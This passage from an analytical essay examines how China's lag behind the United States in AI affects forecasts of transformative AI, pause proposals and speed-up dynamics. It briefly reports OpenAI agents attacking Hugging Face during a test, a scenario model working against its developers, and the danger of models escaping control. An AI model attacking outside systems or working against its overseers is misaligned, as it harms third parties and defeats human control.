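| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 8.5 years | about 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 | 26 years | about 48% |

The same year halves China's chance in the first row and hardly affects it in the last.

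The institute's dates also apply only if most panellists agree that AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The chance by 2050 is 50 per cent under that condition, so the overall chance is about 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent only around 2057, so leaving out the condition moves the median seven years earlier, which is seven times the assumed lag.

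Definitions make a similar difference. The institute's panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10. Transformative AI, which is defined by comparison to the industrial revolution, arguably falls around levels 8 and 9. The panel's chance of it by 2040 would then be 35 per cent if only levels 9 and 10 count, or 70 per cent if level 8 counts too. Yet the same panel's AGI dates imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Many of these experts seem to expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

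*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the Metaculus definition of AGI as both too strict and too loose. The definition requires general robotic abilities, which are lagging, but a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

None of the three forecasts is clearly the best guide. The institute's panel is broader, but it answered before METR's report, and AI was already progressing faster than it expected. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success, but a model measured before the survey closed in May had already reached 3.1 hours. AI Futures has followed recent progress more closely, but its members had to revise their forecasts sharply after one report. Under even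 its most aggressive forecasting model, the AI-driven speed-up that METR's estimates imply for November had less than a 4 per cent chance.

### One year against everything else

These forecasts differ by far more than the one-year lag. The institute's expert median is 19 years later than Metaculus's median for general AI, and more than 20 years later than the AI Futures forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. Much of the difference arises because the forecasts are for different events, but in April Kokotajlo and Lifland were also two years apart on the same event, the automated coder.

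Individual forecasts have also moved by more than a year within months. Between October and June 2026, Metaculus' median for general AI moved 27 months later, to February 2033. Its median for weakly general AI moved ten months earlier over the same period, which only returned it to about where it had been in early 2025, when *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of October 2027. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had previously moved her median for transformative AI from 2052 to 2037.

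Even methods that start from the same evidence give different dates. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's current estimate, gave a median of February 2027. When they instead extrapolated from AI company employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they got mid-2028, about 16 months later.

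Someone forecasting when transformative AI will first arrive anywhere can therefore ignore the lag without much loss and spend the time choosing a definition. Someone forecasting when China will reach it should include the lag, and should estimate it carefully if the forecast covers only a few years. A six-month error in the lag makes almost no difference if the middle half of the forecast for the United States spans 26 years, but if it spans three, the same error can change China's chance of getting there by a given date by more than ten percentage points.

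In the AI 2027 scenario, China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. In August the project's forecasters thought a lag of about six months still looked right for current models. They considered a four-month estimate based on the ECI too short because it implied that China already had a model like Mythos Preview. With a six-month lag, China's dates would be half as far behind the American ones as in the examples above.

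### When the lag matters for first arrival

The result that China hardly affects first arrival depends on the United States continuing at its expected pace. Suppose something halts American progress for d years while China carries on as before. The American date becomes A + d, so:

first arrival = A + (the smaller of d and L)

If China trails the United States by one year and its progress doesn't depend on American models, a halt in American progress can delay the first transformative AI by at most one year. A six-month halt would delay it by six months, but a three-year halt would delay it by only one year, because China would get there first. This limit applies whether the halt results from a deliberate slowdown, a financial crash or a series of accidents.

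If the lag is uncertain, with a mean and standard deviation of one year, a one-year US standstill delays first arrival by about eight months on average and gives China an even chance of being first. A three-year standstill delays first arrival by about 13 months and makes China almost certain to be first. In that case, whether the lag is six months or two years affects the date of first arrival as much as it affects China's own date.

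A disruption of chip production in Taiwan would slow both countries, but perhaps not equally. *Why America Wins* argues that America leads because it has more compute, and that the best chips come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). If the factories in Taiwan stopped, American companies would keep the chips they had but could add few new ones. China would also lose its supply of new Nvidia chips, but could still make its own chips.

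A rough calculation shows how the order might change. At the growth rates given earlier, effective compute grows 15-fold a year in total and three-fold from algorithms alone. Without new chips, only the three-fold growth remains, so American progress slows to ln 3 ÷ ln 15, or 41 per cent, of its former speed. If transformative AI was three years away, it would now be 7.4 years away.

China starts a year behind, so it still needs four years of progress, measured at the old American speed. If each year its training compute doubles using domestic chips and its algorithms improve three-fold, it progresses at ln 6 ÷ ln 15, or 66 per cent, of that speed. It then arrives after six years, well ahead of the United States. With a two-year lag, it would take 7.6 years and arrive slightly after the United States. The size of the lag when the disruption begins would therefore determine which country arrives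 first, and would change the date of first arrival by more than a year.

The doubling is optimistic about China's chip factories, but China's training compute would have to grow by only about 44 per cent a year to tie with the United States after a one-year lag. The calculation also assumes that American companies get no new chips. Any supply from factories outside Taiwan would help those companies, and a war over the island would disrupt much more than the chip supply.

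Faster adoption in China could create another exception. If the United States had the necessary models in 2030 and took five years to put them to use, the economic change would come in 2035. If China had them in 2031 but needed only three years, the change would come there in 2034, a year earlier than in the United States. A forecaster who defines transformative AI by its economic effects therefore can't tell from model tests alone which country will reach it first.

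Even if China is unlikely to win, it could affect first arrival if fear of losing makes American companies and officials hurry. The formulas above leave out this effect because they treat A as fixed. In his simulation of a world without a race, niplav guessed that China would take four years longer to build transformative AI if the United States weren't competing with it. If rivalry speeds up the leader by a quarter as much, first arrival comes a year sooner, which is about 12 times the one-month effect of China's chance of winning.

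## How far a lead lets the United States slow down

If American progress stops while China's continues, the arrival of the first transformative AI can't be delayed by more than China's lag. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, bases a policy on that limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, without halting, so that safety work can keep up. Under his proposal, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in China.

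In a sentence Qian quotes, Amodei writes that without China, the slowdown is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He doesn't give the size of the lead in that sentence. Elsewhere in the essay, he hopes for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and thinks this time could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

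A year or two is longer than the current U.S. lead, which Amodei's own head of national-security policy put at six to nine months in July. Amodei's plan makes more sense with the longer lead he wants. In early 2025, he proposed using export controls to stay two years ahead of China and spending part of that time on safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), Anthropic argued in May that the lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the government closed loopholes in the chip controls and deterred distillation. The September essay likewise combines slowing down with measures to hold China back.

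### A pause while China carries on

Suppose the United States is r years from transformative AI when it pauses for D years, and China is L years behind and continues at the same pace. The United States then reaches transformative AI after r + D years and China after r + L.

If the United States begins a two-year pause with a seven-month lead, transformative AI arrives only seven months later than it would have, and China develops it 17 months before the United States. With a one-year lead, it arrives a year later, and China is first by a year. In both cases, the part of the pause that exceeds the lead delays only the United States.

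Slowing down uses up the lead just as stopping does. If transformative AI is r years away at normal speed and the lead is L years, American companies working at a fraction p of normal speed need r ÷ p years, and they stay ahead only if that is less than r + L. With transformative AI two years away, a one-year lead lets them drop to 67 per cent of normal speed, and a seven-month lead to 77 per cent. With transformative AI six years away, a one-year lead lets them drop only to 86 per cent, because the lead is spread over a longer period.

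A cautious government would also allow for error in the estimate of L. If the lag between laboratories is nine months, give or take three, a nine-month pause has a 50 per cent chance of using up the whole lead, compared with about 16 per cent for a six-month pause and 5 per cent for a four-month one.

### A pause that slows China too

Chinese companies learn from American models, so they might slow down if there were fewer new ones to learn from. Suppose China runs at a fraction s of its former speed from the day the pause begins. It still has L + r years of work to do, measured at the old speed, so it arrives after

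(L + r) ÷ s years

If the United States is two years from transformative AI, and China is one year further behind and moves at 75% of the US pace, China will take four years to get there. The United States could pause for two years, finish its remaining two years of work and arrive at the same time, so in this case a one-year lead covers a two-year pause.

This is an illustration, since nobody has measured s, and the result is optimistic. China would do a year and a half of work during the two-year pause, so it would be half a year ahead of the United States when the pause ended. The United States would catch up only at the finish. To avoid being overtaken at any point, it would have to resume after L ÷ s years, or 16 months.

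China might also keep its full speed at first, because it could still copy existing American models. If it slowed down only after reaching the American level, it would arrive after L + r ÷ s years, or three years and eight months. The United States could therefore pause for up to 20 months without China arriving first.

| China's speed, with transformative AI two years away for the United States | Longest pause with a 7-month lead | Longest pause with a 1-year lead |
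|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 7 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters speed, tie at arrival | 17 months | 24 months |
| Full speed up to the American level, then three-quarters, tie at arrival | 15 months | 20 months |
| Three-quarters speed, China never ahead | 9 months | 16 months |

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is the best attempt to estimate the effect. It puts China six to seven months behind now and 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation recovers about half of that. ChinaTalk suspects that following recovers slightly more, since a follower can also buy the same training data a few months later for much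 less money.

These figures put the loss at about six and a half months in total, whereas s represents a loss that continues for as long as China works alone. At three-quarters speed, China loses 12 months over the four years in the example, nearly twice the estimated loss. If it lost six and a half months once and returned to full speed, a seven-month lead would allow a pause of 13 or 14 months, and a one-year lead would allow about 18. Losing access to American outputs looks like a one-off setback. Losing a steady supply of American ideas could slow China every year, but that supply would end only if American researchers also stopped publishing or talking.

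China does original research on model design, so s is unlikely to be close to zero beyond the American level. If it were, the length of the pause would barely matter. Some people do think China would hardly advance at all. mtslive's *America First* claims that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone.

We could estimate s from the lag if copying became impossible while American companies kept going. The lag would then grow by 1 − s years each year, so a rise from seven months to ten within a year would mean s = 0.75. The new defences against distillation come close to creating these conditions. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see the actions a model takes while programming, and Chinese companies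 can train on those. The limits on rented chips also began within weeks of Anthropic's defences, so if the lag grew, we couldn't tell which of the two had caused it.

### Different ways to slow down

How much a slowdown shrinks the lead also depends on what American companies give up. If they gave up half their compute, they would lose about three months, assuming that effective compute grows 15-fold a year (ln 2 ÷ ln 15 = 0.26 years). The delay would stay at three months as long as their compute then grew at the old rate. ChinaTalk expects restrictions of this kind to use up a good part of the lead, but not all of it.

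Delaying the release of finished models might not shrink the American lead, and might even widen it, because companies that copy the models would have to wait too. The delay gives American companies more time to test a model before the public gets it, but it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside those companies and does little about the danger that a model escapes their control during development.

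Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that measuring the lead in months understates the American position. He sees the real advantage as having about nine times China's compute, which would let the United States run more AI researchers and experiments once it sped up again. He considers several ways this could fail, including China pooling its chips in one project when American companies can't, and export controls no longer working. The compute advantage would also not lengthen the delay if China had already reached transformative AI during the pause.

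### What safety rules and short pauses cost

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that most proposed safety rules would cost far less than a pause. He looks at bills in California and New York that require companies to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic abilities. He guesses that the tests would cost about $25 million, against $25 billion or more to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff and delays would bring the total to about 1 per cent of training costs. He adds another 1 per cent for likely future demands, such as outside audits.

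Alexander estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a safety rule that raised costs by 2 per cent would take three to six days off the lead. He allows that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there could be ten such rules. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10 per cent would take off five to ten months, enough to matter. He also cites a calculation that unrestricted chip sales to China could cut the American compute advantage to about twofold, taking eight to 17 months off the lead. He finds it odd that some of the people who warn most loudly about safety rules support those sales.

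His figures are rough, but the conclusion holds for the rules he discusses. It doesn't apply to Amodei's proposal, which is meant to cause delay.

The pauses that companies took in 2026 were short by this standard. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Axios reported. The largest training run it had planned stayed on hold until 28 August. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and much less than the error in any estimate of the lag. A pause at one company also doesn't reduce the national lead if an American competitor with equally good models keeps working. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that would last until it was confident in new safeguards, according to the Associated Press. A pause with no end date could use up the whole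 lead, but only if the other American companies joined it.

### Whether any lead would be enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead first and would then be more comfortable slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough. She concludes that the problem is largely psychological. People who fear losing can always point to China's electricity, engineers or factories, whatever the tests show, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

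Her point can be put as arithmetic. If the United States leads by L and insists on keeping a lead of at least M, the longest it can pause is L − M. With a seven-month lead, a government that wants to stay six months ahead can pause for one month. If it wants to stay two years ahead, it can't currently slow down at all. And if M rises by as much as L does, extending the lead with export controls will never make room for a pause. A government could prove her wrong by naming M in advance.

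Companies have encouraged this fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the head of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling him that America "must win the AI war". In September 2026, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

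Each month of slowdown brings China up to a month closer. The United States can still slow down somewhat without losing the race, because a two-month delay would leave at least five months of a seven-month lead. Opposing even that delay makes sense only if the two months of lead given up are worth more than two months of safety work.

### Whether a narrow lead makes companies careless

Amodei argues for widening the United States' lead over China because a large lead would give it time to work on safety. In the 2025 interview, he worried that if the two countries were level at every stage, nothing would stop both from pushing ahead.

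LawAI draws the opposite lesson, that the United States and China should race less if they are neck and neck. It compares their situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might accept those terms, but one who starts level with an equally good opponent should look for a way to call off the race. This is compatible with Amodei's argument, because he predicts what frightened competitors will do, while LawAI says what would be wise. His prediction seems the safer guide to how companies behave without an agreement. In a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies said that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

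Widening the lead could also be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* gives another reason for doubt. It describes a mathematical model of a two-player race in which, in one case, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its chip supply is cut.

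### What an agreement with China would change

If both countries pause for D years, both reach transformative AI D years later. The lag stays the same and no longer limits the delay, so a two-year pause delays first arrival by the full two years.

The lead still matters, because it gives the United States time to catch a violation. If China secretly carries on at a fraction c of its normal speed, it needs L ÷ c years to close a lead of L years. With a seven-month lead, inspectors would have seven months to discover a project running at full speed and 28 months to discover one running at quarter speed. An agreement can therefore work with imperfect inspections, provided they find a violation within that time and American companies can restart quickly.

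Verification is harder for AI than it was for missiles. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. He models a speed limit on self-improving AI on the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one running an existing model to answer questions. The employees concede in their letter that the tools for pacing the whole field don't exist yet, and ask the American government to help develop them.

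China would also need a reason to sign. A mutual pause would leave it in second place, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects it to refuse any deal that keeps it there permanently. He thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a deal. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay suggests how it might respond to such pressure. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei is antagonising the country whose help he needs.

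How much an agreement matters depends on how long the safety work would take. If a year is enough, the United States might manage without one, provided China depends heavily on American models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes American legislation that would include speed limits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied the next day that making the risk very small would take many years. No plausible value of L or s allows that much time, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

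The United States and China have started to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The hotline can help contain an accident, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down. At the end of November, Amodei praised the White House for the hotline and for encouraging further cooperation, while Lifland still described a slowdown deal as something to be negotiated.

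## What a year's lead is worth if AI speeds up AI research

When AI progresses faster, a lag of the same length means a larger gap in capability. If AI takes over much of the work of AI research, a US lead of a year or less could become a very large gap, even if the lag itself doesn't grow.

### The same year at two speeds

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the scenario from the AI Futures Project, METR found that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The leader's horizon is longer than the follower's by a factor of

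2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a 12-month lag, the leader's best model can do tasks about 3.3 times as long as the follower's if the length of task that models can do doubles every seven months, and 8 times as long if it doubles every four. When the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks, the follower's can do tasks of almost five hours in the first case and two hours in the second. With a nine-month lag, the ratios are 2.4 and 4.8.

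An eightfold longer horizon doesn't make a model eight times as useful, since people can split many long jobs into short ones.

### How one year becomes three

If China today is where the United States was L years ago, the gap between them is whatever progress the United States made in those L years. Suppose AI now makes American progress m times as fast as before. Then:

gap, in years of progress at the old pace = m × L

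With a one-year lag and m = 3, the gap would be three years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, or 42 points on the ECI. That is more than the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. China might cover it in less than three years, because its own research would also speed up once it had equally good AI.

The number of chips matters more once AI can do AI research, because each copy of an AI researcher needs chips to run. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that soon after AI can do all of this work, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading American company runs 250,000 copies on 6 per cent of its compute. A rival with a quarter of the chips could run about 62,000 on the same share.

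The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that four times the chips would only double the pace of research. The table applies that assumption to a follower that starts a year behind the leader. The follower moves at the old pace until it has the AI that tripled the leader's speed. The table gives progress in years of research at the old pace, counted from when the speed-up begins.

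| Years since the leader's speed-up | Leader's progress | Follower with equal chips | Its lag | Follower with a quarter of the chips | Its lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 year | −1 | 1 year |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 year | 0 | 1 year |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 year | 1.5 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 1 year | 3 | 2 years |

If the follower has as many chips as the leader, the gap between them grows to three years of progress and stays there, while the lag, the time the follower takes to reach the leader's current level, never changes. If the follower has a quarter as many chips, the gap and the lag both keep growing. Faster research by itself therefore widens the gap without lengthening the lag. The lag grows only if the leader also has an advantage, such as more chips, that remains after the follower has equally good AI.

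### What holds the speed-up back

In the example, m is the speed of all AI progress, but AIs that do research mainly speed up the search for better algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that about half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from growing compute, so making algorithmic progress four times as fast only about doubles the overall pace. By the same reasoning, a threefold speed-up in algorithms would make a year's lag worth about two years of progress rather than three.

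However many AI researchers there are to design experiments, running them also takes chips. *AI 2027* imagines a workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, and guesses that it would speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold. This bottleneck would slow China more, because it has fewer chips.

Good ideas may also run out. *AI 2027* gives the example of AI that makes algorithmic research 100 times as fast. The cost of training a model like GPT-4 would then halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before reaching a limit. The leader's algorithms would stop improving at that point, and the follower could catch up. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common complaint that AI agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a follower with the same agents could find the same easy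 improvements a few months later.

There is some evidence for this complaint. METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, after people had already made that training about 33 times as fast. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each further 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 in human work, so $10,000 of human work would have bought roughly 4 per cent. The test is from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were released, and newer models may do better.

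Each round of improvement also takes time, because a company has to train a new model before that model can help with the next round. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can't become infinitely fast unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A nine-month lead is worth three rounds if each takes three months, and nine rounds if each takes one month.

### China's lag in AI 2027

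*AI 2027* shows how a lag measured in months can shrink while the gap in capability grows. In the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its leading company is about six months behind the leading American one. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of the best American model. The Chinese company still progresses at half the American pace, mainly because it has less compute.

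By August 2027 China is two months behind. But AI now makes algorithmic research 25 times as fast at the American company and ten times as fast at the Chinese one. The American speedup rose from ten to 25 between June and August, so the two-month lag is worth between 20 and 50 months of algorithmic progress at the pace of humans working without AI. The six-month lag of 2026, when the American speedup was 1.5, was worth only nine months.

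The two-month lag depends on the theft and is shorter than the one *Why America Wins* gives for the same scenario. In the story, when researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, the company hesitates to stop using it because China is only two months behind.

### Whether the lag grows or shrinks

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progressed gradually, but he withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He compares the race to two cars, where a wind that blows equally on both provides 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration. As the cars speed up, the distance between them grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly. A country that produces only a small part of the world's progress will therefore find it hard to keep a lead of several years as progress speeds up.

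The argument is weaker if the leader's own AI does most of the research and the results stay inside one company, because the wind then blows mostly on one car. In Gan's model, the follower's monthly progress is

own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader. With δ at about 0.11, this closes about a ninth of the gap each month. The leader takes 18 months to get from an automated coder (level 0) to a TED-AI (level 1). The follower starts six months behind, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. Gan fitted these numbers to judgements by the AI Futures Project and calls them illustrative.

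Working through his equations, once as they stand and once with δ set to zero, gives these results:

| Month | Leader | Follower if ideas spread | Its lag | Follower if they don't | Its lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 6 months | −0.06 | 6 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | about 6 months | −0.03 | about 15 months |
| 18 | 1 | 0.35 | about 5 months | −0.01 | about 19 months |

If ideas spread, the gap in capability grows elevenfold, but the lag falls by about a month. If ideas don't spread, the follower hasn't built an automated coder by the time the leader has a TED-AI. The second case is too pessimistic about China, because it assumes the follower does very little original research, and Chinese companies do more than that. Still, keeping American ideas and models from spreading could matter more to the lag than the speed-up does.

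Keeping a model private prevents distillation but doesn't stop ideas from leaking. A leaked idea may be worth less to a company with few chips, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress in pre-training multiplies efficiency by 2.5 a year for models trained with the most compute and by only 1.5 for small ones.

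Secrecy could also slow the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share their improvements, AI progress can become self-reinforcing across the whole field even if it wouldn't within any one organisation. An American company that stopped sharing might therefore gain a longer lead but progress more slowly, especially if its American rivals also stopped sharing.

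### How much AI speeds up research now

The companies themselves publish most of the figures on this. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, including some from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses another, a chart of what OpenAI's researchers spend on AI.

| Source and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 4 times | Extra productivity, as its own staff estimate it |
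| Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times | Lines of code added per engineer per day |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Share of its AI research that Claude leads, as rated by its own models |
| OpenAI, six months to July 2026 | 100 times | Growth in the share of research compute that goes to AI coding |
| OpenAI, February to August 2026 | from almost nothing to about $600 a day | AI use by the median researcher |
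| METR, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Extra productivity, as technical workers in a survey estimate it |

None of these figures measures m. Spending and lines of code measure how much people use AI, which can rise much faster than progress does. Willison guesses that OpenAI's spending jumped in late July because staff got access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Even a fourfold gain in an engineer's productivity wouldn't make research four times as fast if experiments still took as long.

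Two findings come closer to measuring m. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. In November METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Both can be right if the speed-up was too recent in September to count as sustained. METR's estimate is newer and comes from outside the company, though it relies on data from Anthropic.

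If m is 2, a nine-month lag equals 18 months of progress at the old pace. METR's range for m, from 1.3 to 3, gives 12 to 27 months. These figures assume the faster pace lasted all nine months. It probably didn't, so the gap in late 2026 is likely to be smaller.

Whether m keeps rising is a separate question. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even without more human researchers or chips. The condition is:

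return to research × extra research per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

They put the first factor at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each ECI point has to increase research by more than about 15 per cent.

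Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimate, their productivity has risen by about 9 per cent for each point. To reach the threshold, engineers would have to be roughly ten times as productive. The paper considers even fourfold an overestimate, but it expects the gain per point to be rising, so the condition could be met soon. The calculation is rough, and a company could double its pace without meeting the condition.

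Some researchers expect a much larger speed-up later. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that if AI comes to do all AI research and each advance then speeds up the next, there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. A one-year lead at that time would probably be worth more than three years of progress, as in the example with m = 3. The paper acknowledges that its results depend heavily on guesswork.

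### What this changes for forecasts

If AI speeds up American AI research, transformative AI first arrives sooner, whether China is six months or two years behind. The AI Futures forecasts already include this speed-up.

The feedback has a larger effect on forecasts of when China will reach transformative AI. In Gan's model, a six-month lag shrinks to about five months if American ideas keep spreading and grows to more than a year and a half if they don't. A one-year lag falls between the two. To forecast the balance of power on the day the United States reaches transformative AI, a forecaster also needs m, the factor by which progress has sped up. If the lag is nine months and progress has been ten times as fast as it used to be, China is behind on that day by an amount of progress that would have taken seven and a half years at the old pace, but it could still reach transformative AI nine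 months later.

### Could a lead of months become permanent?

Some people expect the first country to automate AI research to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough military and economic superiority to dominate every other country. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they reason that once progress depends only on how good a country's AI is at research, any lead can only grow, so even a small one becomes impossible to overcome.

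The claim that the gap "can only grow" is too strong. In the example with equal chips, the gap stopped growing once the follower had the same AI. It would keep growing only if the leader continued to accelerate or kept an advantage in chips. Even then, the follower might be only a few months behind, so the leader would have to use its superiority before the follower got the same technology.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the leader could use its lead to dominate its rivals. With current security, a competitor that can run and improve stolen models might keep catching up, and one that feared domination could resort to sabotage or attack. The paper also cites the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. Even if a leader made seven years' worth of discoveries in nine months, it would have only those nine months to build anything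 with them.

The delay matters less for hacking, which needs few new factories. In *AI 2027*, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". A successful attack might let the leader stop its rival from ever catching up, but it would have to be reliable enough for a government to risk nuclear retaliation.

Dominance could come more slowly through the economy. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economies in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use improves the AI. Leaving out the limits on hardware and any constant advantage, the two gaps change as follows:

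change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × deployment gap

Deployment means how widely the economy uses AI. If imitation makes each gap shrink when the other is zero, λ₁ and λ₂ are negative. The gaps can still grow together if β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂. For example, if each gap alone would shrink at 20 per cent a year, equal gaps grow at 10 per cent a year when β and ρ are both 0.3, but shrink at 10 per cent a year when both are 0.1.

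Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values. Imitation eroded the early lead in some, while in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without self-improving AI. The follower had a much better chance of preventing such dominance if it acted while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of AI, so the simulations don't show how likely either outcome is.

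This slower route might favour China more than a race between laboratories would, because it depends more on fast adoption and plentiful electricity, though chips still matter. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, likewise treats better software as only one of three feedback loops that could speed up AI.

A lead of nine months or a year could therefore give the United States a permanent advantage, but only under three conditions. The speed-up would have to be several times larger than the doubling of pace that METR estimated in November, American companies would have to keep their methods and weights from China, and the government would have to turn the lead into lasting power within months. AI companies can at least try to measure the speed-up as it happens, but nobody has tested whether a government could ensure the other two conditions.
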